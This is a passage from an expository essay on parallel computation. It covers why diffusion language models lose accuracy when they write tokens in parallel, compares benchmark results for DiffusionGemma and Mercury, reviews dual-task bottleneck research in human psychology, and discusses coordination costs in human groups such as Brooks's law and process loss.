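Most practical systems divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. This allows answers of any length and lets the model reuse its calculations from earlier blocks.

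### Why some tokens can't be filled in together

Within a round, the model can't base its choice of a word on the words it is choosing at other positions. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with New York and Mexico City. Suppose each name is right half the time. The first word is then "New" or "Mexico" with equal probability, and the second is "York" or "City" with equal probability. If the model draws each word separately from these probabilities, called marginal distributions, all four combinations are equally likely, so half the results are "New City" or "Mexico York". An autoregressive model chooses the second word based on the first, so after writing "New" it would continue with "York".

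Picking the most likely token at each position doesn't solve the problem. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) gives an example with 100 sequences: 34 start with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. The most common pair is A′B, but A is more likely than A′ on its own, so the model writes AB.

Requiring high confidence doesn't always prevent errors either. One of Kang and colleagues' tasks is to replace exactly one item in a list, chosen at random. In a list of ten, each item has a 90% chance of staying, so a model that picks the likeliest option everywhere keeps all ten and always fails. A 95% threshold prevents this by making the model fill in one position at a time. But in a list of 100, each item has a 99% chance of staying, so the model keeps the whole list in the first round and fails again.

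Putting a list in random order is harder still, because no item may appear twice. According to Kang and colleagues' formula, a model that shuffles ten names two at a time produces a valid list about 25% of the time, while one that writes all ten at once succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts. Copying or reversing a list avoids this problem because the input determines every token.

The conditional total correlation measures how strongly tokens depend on one another. It is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. In the city example, each word has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, so the total correlation is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly trained model's output differs from the true distribution by at least the sum, over all rounds, of the total correlation among the tokens written in each round. With the best possible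 grouping of tokens, adding rounds never raises this minimum error, and it reaches zero at one token per round.

Committing only confident predictions reduces such errors but limits speed. A token with a 95% probability carries 0.07 bits of information, compared with three bits for a token with a probability of one in eight. Fu and colleagues prove that under a confidence rule, the number of rounds is at least the total information in the text divided by the information the rule allows per round. Surprising text therefore takes more rounds than predictable text of the same length. They reduced rounds by 26–61% at similar accuracy, partly by having the model commit some uncertain tokens early. For example, a variable name in a program may be hard to predict, but knowing it makes many later tokens easy to predict.

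### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts the next few tokens. The large model then calculates, in one pass, the probability it would have given each token in the draft. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected one. The small model then continues from there.

The acceptance rule gives the output exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the large model alone. Suppose that after "New", the small model gives "York" 80% and "Jersey" 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The program always accepts "Jersey", which the small model proposes too rarely. It accepts "York" with probability 60/80, or 75%, and otherwise writes "Jersey". "York" then appears 80% × 75% = 60% of the time and "Jersey" 40%, matching the large model's probabilities. In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and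 the small one gives it q, the program accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p > q, in proportion to p − q.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with 90% probability, a draft of eight tokens gives an average of 6.1 tokens per pass, including the one the large model adds itself. At 70% acceptance, the average is 3.2. These figures fit the range of three to six tokens per pass that Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives for the best current systems. A longer draft hardly helps at 70% acceptance, because the average can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. One wrong guess makes everything after it useless, as also happens when a research team plans several experiments ahead.

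The two approaches can also work together. The Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion model can draft several tokens by diffusion and then check them autoregressively (Fruytier, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *PIG*).

### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Liu and colleagues prove that if each forward pass of a diffusion model can compute only TC0 functions, the whole model can solve only TC0 problems, even with infinitely many denoising steps. The formal proof covers models that remove Gaussian noise from numbers, as image generators do, but not models that fill in masked tokens. It also assumes that the network is well trained and that the answer's intrinsic dimension, a measure of its complexity, doesn't grow with the problem.

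Under those conditions, a fixed number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time. A majority vote over many runs removes the remaining errors. The steps and the vote together still have constant depth, so the problem is in TC0.

Svete and Sabharwal reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that masked diffusion models can solve every problem that a chain of thought can. But they also prove a counterpart of Liu and colleagues' result. A model that fills in blanks in random order and predicts every blank perfectly can't compute anything outside AC0, however many rounds it takes. This is because the final answer might be the first blank it fills in. It would then have to predict the answer from the question alone, so a single pass must be enough to solve the problem.

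The ball under five cups shows why the order matters. Suppose the model has a blank for the ball's position after each of 1,024 swaps. If it has to fill in the last blank first, it must solve the whole problem in one pass. If it can choose the order, it fills in the blanks from first to last, working out one swap at a time, so it never has to learn to predict the final position in one pass.

Svete and Sabharwal therefore drop both assumptions. In their version, a planner chooses which positions to fill and a predictor fills them, so the predictor needs to be accurate only at those positions. They prove the following results for an input of length N.

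| Rounds | Blank positions available | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Polynomial in N | AC0 problems only |
| About log N | About N | Any automaton, including the five cups |
| About (log N)^d | Polynomial in N | Exactly AC^d, the problems for AND, OR and NOT circuits of that depth |
| T | T + (N + T)² | Anything a chain of thought can solve in T steps |

Across all values of d, the third row covers all of NC, so a diffusion model could follow the cups in about ten rounds instead of 1,024. For P-complete problems, such as circuit evaluation and linear programming, a polylogarithmic number of rounds isn't enough unless NC equals P. Svete and Sabharwal expect an ordinary chain of thought to be more efficient on these problems because it can reuse its earlier calculations.

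Imitating a chain of thought can also take many blank positions. For an input of 1,024 tokens and 1,024 steps, the last row allows for over four million. Most are there because a diffusion model attends to text in both directions but has to imitate a model that attends only to earlier text. Svete and Sabharwal also assume an ideal planner, and suspect that such planning would be hard for transformers to learn.

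The number of rounds also depends on how success is measured. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) considers both perplexity, which reflects how plausible the tokens are on average, and the share of whole texts that contain an error. Under mild conditions, a masked diffusion model can reach near-optimal perplexity in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the length of the text. To keep the share of texts with errors low, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the length. For example, a 1,000-token proof with a 0.1% chance of error at each token does very well on average but has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake.

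Svete and Sabharwal note that such analyses usually assume random unmasking and nearly perfect prediction, so the result may not apply to a model that chooses its order well. But choosing the order mainly helps with long calculations. A shuffled list takes almost no calculation, but its items have to be coordinated, so writing two at once is unsafe in any order. A sudoku has only one solution, so its cells don't need to be coordinated under the true distribution, but finding that solution may take many steps.

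### How much accuracy parallel writing costs

ParallelBench contains 17 tasks, including managing a queue of customers, writing sentences and solving puzzles. Kang and colleagues tested mainly LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. When it wrote one token at a time, it was nearly perfect at replacing a random customer in a queue but under 50% accurate at replacing the customer in a specified place. When it wrote more tokens per round, its accuracy fell rapidly on the random task but stayed about the same on the specified-place task. Further training brought accuracy on the specified-place task to nearly 100%, even with parallel writing, but didn't fix the random task. The theory predicts this, because better training can correct a model's mistakes but can't remove the dependence between tokens.

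The model's grammar also got worse as it wrote more tokens at once, and fastest when it had to make a sentence out of unrelated words. Having the model reason before answering reduced the damage on the queue tasks but took eight times as many tokens.

Better rules for choosing tokens could recover some of the lost speed. Kang and colleagues found that using the ideal threshold for each question would give a much better trade-off than using one threshold for all. Fruytier and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict when tokens written together would differ from those the model would write one at a time. On LLaDA, this allowed up to 1.7 times as many tokens per pass as a standard confidence rule, at the same accuracy.

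*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, January 2026) reports a broader test of eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks. The models were still less accurate than autoregressive models of similar size. Those that came closest generally used small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, worked in blocks of four tokens and committed only one token per round, which eliminates the speed advantage.

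Zhong and colleagues also recorded the order in which a 100-billion-parameter model, LLaDA2-flash, settled its tokens. They measured this order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and about 0 for an order unrelated to position. In mathematics, reasoning and programming, τ was above 0.8 within blocks, so the model settled fewer than one in ten pairs of tokens in reverse order. The tokens it wrote at the same time were mostly line breaks, punctuation, formatting and stock phrases. In Sudoku, however, the model tended to fill in the easier blanks first.

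### DiffusionGemma and Mercury

DiffusionGemma allows an unusually direct comparison because Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters, and it can still write one token at a time with the same weights. In diffusion mode, it starts each block with 256 random tokens instead of masks. In every round, it keeps its most certain predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens, so any token can still change until the block is finished. It stops when its predictions are confident and stable, after about 12 rounds on average and 48 at most.

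The figures below come from Google DeepMind's own tests, with reasoning turned on. They include results for Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, which Google DeepMind tested through the model's public interface.

| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
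| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 with speculative decoding | 600 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 |

DiffusionGemma averages about 20 tokens per forward pass. Each pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 for Gemma 4 without speculative decoding, so DiffusionGemma writes about seven times as fast. It is still about five times as fast when Gemma 4 uses speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma loses negligible accuracy on school mathematics but a large amount on competition problems, where the same weights score 15 points higher when they write one token at a time. The diffusion mode also reasons at less length, which may explain some of that gap.

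Much of the speed came from a second stage of training, which raised the average from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20 and improved the model's scores. Google DeepMind explains that this training makes the model more certain of its predictions. Certainty reduces the need for coordination between tokens, since a model that always answers "New York" will never write "New City". Greater certainty probably also makes the answers less varied.

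Diffusion's speed advantage is greatest when a processor serves one user. DiffusionGemma evaluates 256 positions in every pass but settles only about 20 of them, so it does far more computation per token. With one user, the extra computation adds little time, just as ParaThinker's extra paths did on a single processor. With around 32 simultaneous requests, ordinary Gemma 4 starts to produce more tokens in total, so diffusion can lower the throughput of a busy server.

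Mercury 2's mathematics score shows that a diffusion model can do well on hard reasoning. But its size isn't public and its speed depends on Inception's hardware, so we can't tell from the comparison how much accuracy it loses by using diffusion. In 2025, Kang and colleagues tested the original Mercury on lists of 5 to 20 names. It reversed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them fell sharply as the lists got longer. Ordinary models did better at shuffling than at reversing. Neither test covers Mercury 3, the October 2026 version.

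### Faster writing or a shorter chain of reasoning

Writing 20 tokens per pass divides the number of passes by about 20, but the number still grows in proportion to the length of the text. On AIME problems, DiffusionGemma wrote an average of 6,445 tokens in 391 passes, which took 4.7 seconds. A solution twice as long would have twice as many blocks, and the model can't start a block until it has finished the one before. In Svete and Sabharwal's construction for the cups, by contrast, doubling the number of swaps adds only about one round.

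The number of tokens per pass also falls as problems get harder. DiffusionGemma averaged 23 on GSM8K, 19 on AIME and 15 on competitive programming. Zhong and colleagues found that the text models write in parallel is mostly formatting and stock phrases. Together, these results suggest that much of the gain comes from predictable text. Writing "therefore, the answer is" in one pass instead of several saves time, but the model still needs the result of the previous step of the argument.

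Sudoku is the most likely case of a diffusion model actually shortening the chain of sequential steps. Before training on sudoku, DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles, even with about 41 rounds per block. After training, it solved 84% with about 11 rounds. A typical puzzle has more than 40 blanks, so the model must often have settled several in the same round. But all the puzzles were the same size, so we can't tell how quickly the number of rounds would grow on larger grids.

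## Why people make one decision at a time

A diffusion model can settle several sudoku cells in the same round, but a person usually works them out one at a time. The brain does have parallel hardware, with roughly a hundred billion neurons and about a million signals arriving side by side from each eye, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). In the jobs described so far, a step had to wait when it needed the result of an earlier one, but people often put off one decision until they have made another even when the two are unrelated.

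### Two signals and two responses

Psychologists measure this with an experiment. A tone sounds, and the participant presses one key if it is low and another if it is high. A moment later a letter appears on a screen, and the participant says its name. If the gap between the tone and the letter is long, both responses take about as long as they would alone. As the gap shrinks, the key press stays about as fast, but the spoken response gets slower. This slowing is called the psychological refractory period effect. Telford described it in 1931 and named it after the short interval in which a neuron that has just fired won't normally fire again.

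Choices like these typically take 300 to 600 milliseconds on their own, and a short gap can add several hundred more. *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston, 1999) tested six people and found an average delay of 353 milliseconds in the first session.

Difficulty moving the fingers can't explain the delay. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994), a review of the evidence, lists experiments that found the delay when people responded with a hand and the voice, a hand and the eyes, or the voice and a foot. It also appears when people hear one signal and see the other. But there is very little delay if they don't have to respond to the first signal.

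### The central-bottleneck model

Each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. A person can perceive one signal while responding to another, but can select only one response at a time. Alan Welford proposed this explanation in 1952, and Pashler later tested it in detail.

Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 150 and action 100, so each task takes 350 alone. If the tone and the letter arrive together, the person perceives both by 100 milliseconds, but is busy choosing a key until 250. Only then can they select the word, which they say at 500. In general, writing P, C and A for the three stages (C for choosing), the reaction time to the letter is

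RT(letter) = max(P(letter), P(tone) + C(tone) − gap) + C(letter) + A(letter)

With these numbers, the reaction time is 500 milliseconds with no gap, 450 with a gap of 50, and 350 with any gap of 150 or more. At short gaps, shortening the gap by a millisecond adds a millisecond of waiting, so a graph of reaction time against gap has a slope of −1. Pashler reports that measured slopes often approach −1.

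Other theories could also produce such a slope. The model's predictions are more distinctive when an experimenter makes one stage harder. The table shows the effect of lengthening a stage by 50 milliseconds in this example.

| Stage that takes 50 ms longer | Key press | Spoken response, no gap | Spoken response, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the tone or choosing the key | 50 ms later | 50 ms later | No change |
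| Pressing the key | 50 ms later | No change | No change |
| Perceiving the letter | No change | No change | 50 ms later |
| Choosing or saying the word | No change | 50 ms later | 50 ms later |

Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who is waiting anyway can fill out a deposit slip slowly without leaving the bank any later. Similarly, a faint letter slows the response when it appears alone, but when it comes soon after the signal for another task, much of the extra time needed to recognize it overlaps with the wait. Several experiments found this pattern.

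Experiments also supported the other predictions. In one, people responded to one signal by pressing keys and to another by speaking. Pressing three keys instead of one took about 489 milliseconds longer but delayed the spoken response by only 64 milliseconds, so most of the pressing didn't delay speech. In another, people pressed keys in response to shapes of different sizes. Shuffling which key went with which size slowed the choice by about 60 milliseconds, regardless of the time between the two signals.

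Pashler also gave people a series of ten signals that all followed the same rule. They responded faster when they could see the next signal in advance, because they could perceive it while still dealing with the current one. But their speed was still limited by how quickly they could select each response. In the numerical example, this overlap would raise throughput from one response every 350 milliseconds to at most one every 150, a speedup of 2.3. Amdahl's formula gives the same limit for a job that is 43% serial.

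These are all quick reactions, and deliberate thought is harder to time. But Pashler reports that recalling a memorized word and rotating an image in the mind also have to wait. In informal studies by Pashler and Quincy-Robyn Whipple, silently subtracting seven repeatedly interfered greatly with selecting responses. This suggests that silent reasoning is limited by the same bottleneck, although informal studies are weak support for such a broad conclusion.

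### Sharing capacity or taking turns

People might instead work on both choices at once, with less mental capacity for each, as in a model Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicœur published in 2003. In the example, splitting the capacity equally would make each choice take 300 milliseconds instead of 150, so both responses would come at 500 milliseconds. With taking turns, the key press comes at 350 milliseconds and the spoken response at 500. If the total capacity is fixed, sharing it therefore delays the key press without making the spoken response any earlier.

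The bottleneck and capacity-sharing theories are hard to tell apart, because someone who gives the tone all of their capacity until they have chosen a key will behave exactly as if there were a bottleneck. Experimenters usually encourage this by asking for a fast response to the first signal. Pashler therefore told people to treat two tasks as equally important. If they had shared capacity, the two responses should often have been slow together. Some people gave both responses almost at once, but with so little variation in timing that they had probably selected them in turn and held one back. Most gave one response clearly before the other, as the bottleneck model predicts. Pashler cautions that one experiment can't rule out sharing.

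Performance over several minutes also can't show whether people share their attention between two tasks or switch rapidly from one to the other. A driver who puts more effort into the road and less into a conversation could be attending to both at once, or could be alternating between them and giving the road more of the time.

David Meyer and David Kieras proposed another explanation, that people postpone a choice because the instructions encourage them to. In their model, practice turns verbal instructions into direct rules that can run in parallel. A separate control process may still delay one task, for example so that the responses come in the order the experimenter wants.

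Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tested this by removing the required order of responses. People said "one", "two" or "three" in response to a low, medium or high tone and pressed a key to show the position of a circle. They earned bonuses for speed. In a second version with new participants, the keys didn't line up with the circle's positions, which made the choice harder. The table gives average reaction times.

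| Task | Session | Both tasks at once | One task alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, with easy keys | 2 | 725 ms | 604 ms | 121 ms |
| Tone, with easy keys | 5 | 456 ms | 445 ms | 11 ms |
| Circle, with easy keys | 2 | 352 ms | 306 ms | 46 ms |
| Circle, with easy keys | 5 | 283 ms | 279 ms | 4 ms |
| Tone, with hard keys | 2 | 1,178 ms | 656 ms | 522 ms |
| Tone, with hard keys | 6 | 565 ms | 469 ms | 96 ms |
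| Circle, with hard keys | 2 | 965 ms | 673 ms | 292 ms |
| Circle, with hard keys | 6 | 522 ms | 466 ms | 56 ms |

With the easy keys, about 2,000 trials of each task nearly eliminated the slowdown from doing both at once. Schumacher and colleagues then told the same people always to respond to the tone first. The delay came back when the two tasks started close together, which suggests that the instructions had caused at least part of it. With the hard keys, five of the eleven participants ended up with almost no slowdown, while four were still about 170 milliseconds slower when they did both tasks. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that some people schedule their tasks more cautiously than others.

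### Whether practice removes the bottleneck

Defenders of the bottleneck had several replies. Tombu (2003) argued in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* that flaws in experiments of this kind could have hidden some interference. Two experiments designed to reduce those flaws found statistically significant interference.

In *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*, Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005) showed that even a strictly serial mind could produce results like these. They used ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that can follow only one rule at a time, each taking about 50 milliseconds. At first, the model looks up its instructions, retrieves the right response and checks the result, which takes 33 steps for the two tasks together. With practice, it combines these steps into three rules, one to prepare and one for each task.

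The two tasks then rarely interfere with each other. In the model, perceiving the circle takes 50 milliseconds and perceiving the tone takes 130. The key can be chosen between 50 and 100 milliseconds and the word between 130 and 180, so neither choice has to wait. Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues tried to make the choices overlap by showing the circle later or making its task harder, but they still found almost no delay. The model can explain this because the timing of each step varies from trial to trial, so the steps still overlap only occasionally. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the expected delay is often under 10 milliseconds.

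In the easy version of their experiment, Schumacher and colleagues excluded one of the eight participants for making too many errors. The other seven were still slowed on the tone task by 11 milliseconds, give or take 10. Measurements that uncertain can't distinguish a mind with no bottleneck from one with a very short bottleneck.

Longer training has given mixed results. In the study by Van Selst and colleagues, the average delay fell from 353 to about 40 milliseconds after 36 sessions, and it disappeared for one of the six participants. Making individual stages harder continued to have the effects that the bottleneck model predicts. But *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington, 2006) reported four later experiments in which practiced people still showed some interference but no sign of a bottleneck, and concluded that practice can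 eliminate the bottleneck. In 2025, *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* still described both the structural and the strategic explanations as viable.

Researchers haven't been able to decide between them using brain imaging. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* links the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the sides of the front of the brain, both to the response-selection bottleneck and to interference between simpler tasks that involve no choice of response. The region might be managing conflicts that arise elsewhere, so activity there doesn't show that it contains a single device for choosing responses. In 2009, Paul Dux, René Marois and colleagues reported results consistent with training shortening the bottleneck. Training made the prefrontal cortex process each task faster, and they found no sign that it had moved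 the tasks elsewhere or given each its own group of neurons.

The theories agree that people are slow at doing two unfamiliar things at once, and that practice on simple tasks can remove most of the slowdown. Research consists largely of decisions that nobody has practiced thousands of times, so the results for beginners probably apply to it better than the results for practiced people.

### Why a brain would have a bottleneck

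A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain why people make one decision at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it can fly, navigate, court and fight. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Calling the limit an "attentional bottleneck" doesn't explain it unless somebody can say what in the brain is in short supply. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* similarly argues that researchers have labeled the overloaded stage without explaining why it overloads more easily than other stages.

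People may make one decision at a time because different tasks use the same neurons. Pashler sketched a network in which each response is a different pattern of activity across one set of units. The units can't settle into two patterns at once, so the network can't select two responses at once. Pashler called this a conjecture and saw no independent reason why responses should share units while signals don't.

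Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have since suggested that people have to take turns between tasks because the brain shares representations among them, which speeds up learning. Suppose a network learns to read color words and to name colors. If it uses the same units to represent "red" in both tasks, what it learns from one can help with the other. But if it has to read the word "green" and name a red patch at the same moment, those units have to represent both colors, and the answers may get mixed up. In their models, even a modest amount of sharing severely limits how many tasks a large network can perform at once.

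Evidence in people is mixed on whether tasks interfere because they share representations. If they do, very different tasks should interfere less. But Pashler found delays of hundreds of milliseconds between tasks as different as judging a tone and recalling a memorized word, and in one comparison two identical tasks interfered hardly more than two different ones. However, Ruthruff and colleagues report that the interference remaining after practice is especially large for certain pairings, such as pressing keys in response to sounds while naming things on a screen. They suggest that the tasks' internal codes compete, which fits shared representations better than a single queue. Unfamiliar tasks may all rely on the same general-purpose machinery and become more separate with practice, although the training study by Dux and colleagues found no such separation in the prefrontal cortex.

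People may also make one decision at a time because they have only one body to control. An animal steering toward food can move in only one direction at a time, so it has little use for several plans at once. Zheng and Meister propose that human thought evolved from this kind of navigation and inherited its limit. For example, memory champions often learn a long list by imagining a walk and placing the items along the route. The proposal may explain where the limit came from, but not why the brain never lost it. A person can press a key and say a word at the same time, and silent thoughts don't compete for control of the body.

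### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also ask why human behavior conveys so little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. A memory champion needed 12.74 seconds to memorize the order of a shuffled deck of cards. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion memorized about 18 bits per second.

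The other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the rate of behavior.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only differences that affect the result of a task, such as which key a typist presses, and ignores how hard they press it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how fast the brain computes. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses between two moves conveys at most one bit, however many positions they considered.

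A low rate of thought doesn't prove that thinking is serial, because ten trains of thought that each produced one bit per second would have the same total rate as one that produced ten. Better evidence comes from the reaction-time experiments and from two observations that Zheng and Meister point out. People at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Examining all the moves at once would give a player a huge advantage under a time limit, so presumably grandmasters would do it if they could.

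### What might hold for other minds

Some researchers build a serial step into their models of the mind. In ACT-R, perception, memory and movement can run in parallel, but only one rule at a time can act on their results. Soar, another model, repeatedly proposes possible actions, selects one and applies it. In *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, a developer who blogs as scijones writes that Soar runs largely on a single processor core and that some serial bottleneck seems inescapable for complex decisions.

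A program can select several responses at once, at least for simple tasks. Meyer and Kieras's model, EPIC, also uses steps of about 50 milliseconds, but any number of its rules can act in the same step. The 50-millisecond step, the delays of several hundred milliseconds and the ten bits per second are findings or estimates about people, and nothing suggests that they apply to other kinds of mind.

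The explanation from shared representations might apply to any network that reuses the same units for different tasks. But a language model can avoid the conflict because its learned connections stay fixed while it answers. A server can apply them to thousands of conversations at once and keep the working state of each one separate, so none has to wait for the others. A brain can't do this because it holds both its knowledge and its current activity in the same set of neurons.

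The need to act coherently is harder to avoid. If two parts of a mind make conflicting decisions about the same body, bank account or research plan, something has to settle the conflict. The blogger scijones points out that members of a swarm that has to behave as one mind could act quickly on their own information, but would eventually have to agree on what had happened and resolve any contradictions. This is the coherency penalty in Gunther's law, and it depends on how often the members have to agree. A person has to settle on one movement several times a second, while a thousand copies of a researcher working on separate problems might need to compare notes only once a week.

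## How much faster groups of people solve problems

A group can make several decisions at once even if each member can make only one at a time, but the members then have to tell one another what they decided. Frederick Brooks learned how much this can slow a project in the 1960s, while managing the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. He published the lesson, now known as Brooks's law, in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

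### Why extra people can delay a project

Newcomers have to learn about the project, and the people teaching them have to stop working on it. Suppose ten programmers have six weeks of work left and a manager doubles the team. If each newcomer needs four weeks of full-time training from one of the original programmers, nobody makes any progress in those four weeks. The twenty programmers then need three more weeks, so the project takes seven weeks instead of six. With twelve weeks of work left, doubling the team would have saved two weeks.

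A larger team also spends more time keeping its members informed. In Gunther's law, this coherency loss grows with the number of pairs of members, n(n − 1)/2. If every pair talked for five minutes a week, each member of a team of ten would spend 45 minutes a week talking. In a team of fifty, which has 1,225 pairs, each member would spend about four hours.

Finally, some work can't be divided. Brooks thought this was true of many programming tasks because debugging is sequential. A programmer often has to fix one fault before the next one shows up.

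Brooks called his law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an "outrageous oversimplification". Each new person needs to be trained only once, so the law is a better argument against adding people near a deadline than against starting with a large team.

### Process loss

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the name "process loss" to the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' abilities and what it actually achieves. Part of the loss comes from poor coordination and part from reduced effort, which Amdahl's formula has no term for. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had found decades earlier that people pulling a rope together exert less force than the sum of their separate pulls. In a 1974 experiment by Alan Ingham and colleagues, blindfolded volunteers pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling behind them, even though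 they were alone and had nobody to coordinate with.

How much a group could achieve depends on how the task combines its members' work. Suppose three people would take 20, 30 and 60 minutes to do a job alone.

| Kind of task | What the group needs | Time with no process loss |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The members' work adds up, as in stuffing envelopes | 10 minutes |
| Disjunctive | One member's answer is enough, as in solving a riddle | 20 minutes |
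| Conjunctive | Everyone has to finish, as in a group hike | 60 minutes |

Compared with the fastest member, the group's speedup is 2, 1 or one third. Compared with the slowest, it is 6, 3 or 1.

### Groups of three against individuals

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, compared groups with individuals on a task of adjustable difficulty. Participants tried to assign students to rooms the students liked while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the versions by difficulty according to how long a computer program took to find the best solution.

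The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. Some of them then did five new tasks, either alone (234 people) or in groups of three (196 groups). Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew three people who had worked alone and picked one of them, either at random or for the best score, speed or efficiency in the first round.

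Average time rose from about two minutes on the easiest task to six on the hardest. Groups finished sooner than a randomly picked individual only on the harder tasks. On the hardest task they were about as fast as the individual picked for speed. Their solutions were better than a random individual's but slightly worse than those of the individual picked for high scores.

Almaatouq and colleagues conclude that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on the hardest task. They define efficiency as score divided by elapsed time, without dividing by the number of people. A three-person group that takes as long as its fastest member would have taken alone has a speedup of 1 over that person and uses three times the labor.

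The software recorded the time of every move, which showed where groups gained and lost time. Groups produced a first solution sooner at every level of difficulty. They took about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than the fastest individuals to reach their best solution on the easiest task, but about a fifth of a standard deviation less time on the hardest. After finding their best solution, groups spent longer trying alternatives and longer deciding to submit. They also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the high-scoring individuals.

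The time lost at the end stayed roughly constant as the tasks got harder, while the time saved earlier grew. This resembles Gustafson's argument that a fixed delay matters less in a larger job. It could also mean that part of the delay is avoidable, and Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting one member submit without waiting for agreement. They can't tell whether groups saved time by dividing the work, by taking turns to think and move, or by settling for a good enough solution.

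Groups don't always have an advantage on complex tasks. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* describes a citizen-science task in which pairs did no better than individuals in most situations, and people became slower when they switched to working in pairs. *The Task Space*, which proposes 24 dimensions for describing team tasks, explains why conflicting findings are hard to reconcile. Without a common way to describe tasks, researchers can't tell whether a result failed to replicate or the second task was too different.

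Larger groups may do better than the rope-pulling experiments suggest. *Many Hands Don't Always Make Light Work* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues in which people put in less effort when working in a team but collaborated more as the team grew. In the larger teams, the gains from collaboration outweighed the lost effort.

### How people divide labor

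Someone who doesn't help with a group task may be lazy, or may have noticed that another helper wouldn't speed up the work. Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues showed 286 people pictures of dinner parties at which every guest but one was washing dishes or preparing a salad. The participants found the idle guest's behavior more acceptable when there was less work to do and when there were more guests.

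*People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four experiments with 1,124 participants, and also varied the number of sinks and tools. Its version of Amdahl's law calculates how much faster the group would finish if the idle guest helped. Suppose half the job is carrying plates, which anyone can do, and half is washing them at a single sink. A second person makes the job 1.33 times as fast, but a sixth makes it only about 1.03 times as fast. This model matched people's judgments better than simpler rules based only on group size or the amount of work. People therefore seem to have a fairly good sense of diminishing returns, although the experiments measured opinions about idleness, not how long groups took.

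Bottlenecks also affect how people divide work. Fry cooks can each prepare whole orders side by side, while in a fine restaurant one cook makes the sauces and another roasts the meat. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) reports seven large experiments with pairs of people and pairs of AI agents. Its theory is that partners should specialize when bottlenecks prevent them from doing the same work at once, and human teams closely matched its predictions. The AI agents mostly divided the work in similar ways, but they sometimes got around a bottleneck with timing too precise for people. This suggests that the best division of labor depends partly on how well workers can coordinate.

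### Open-source software

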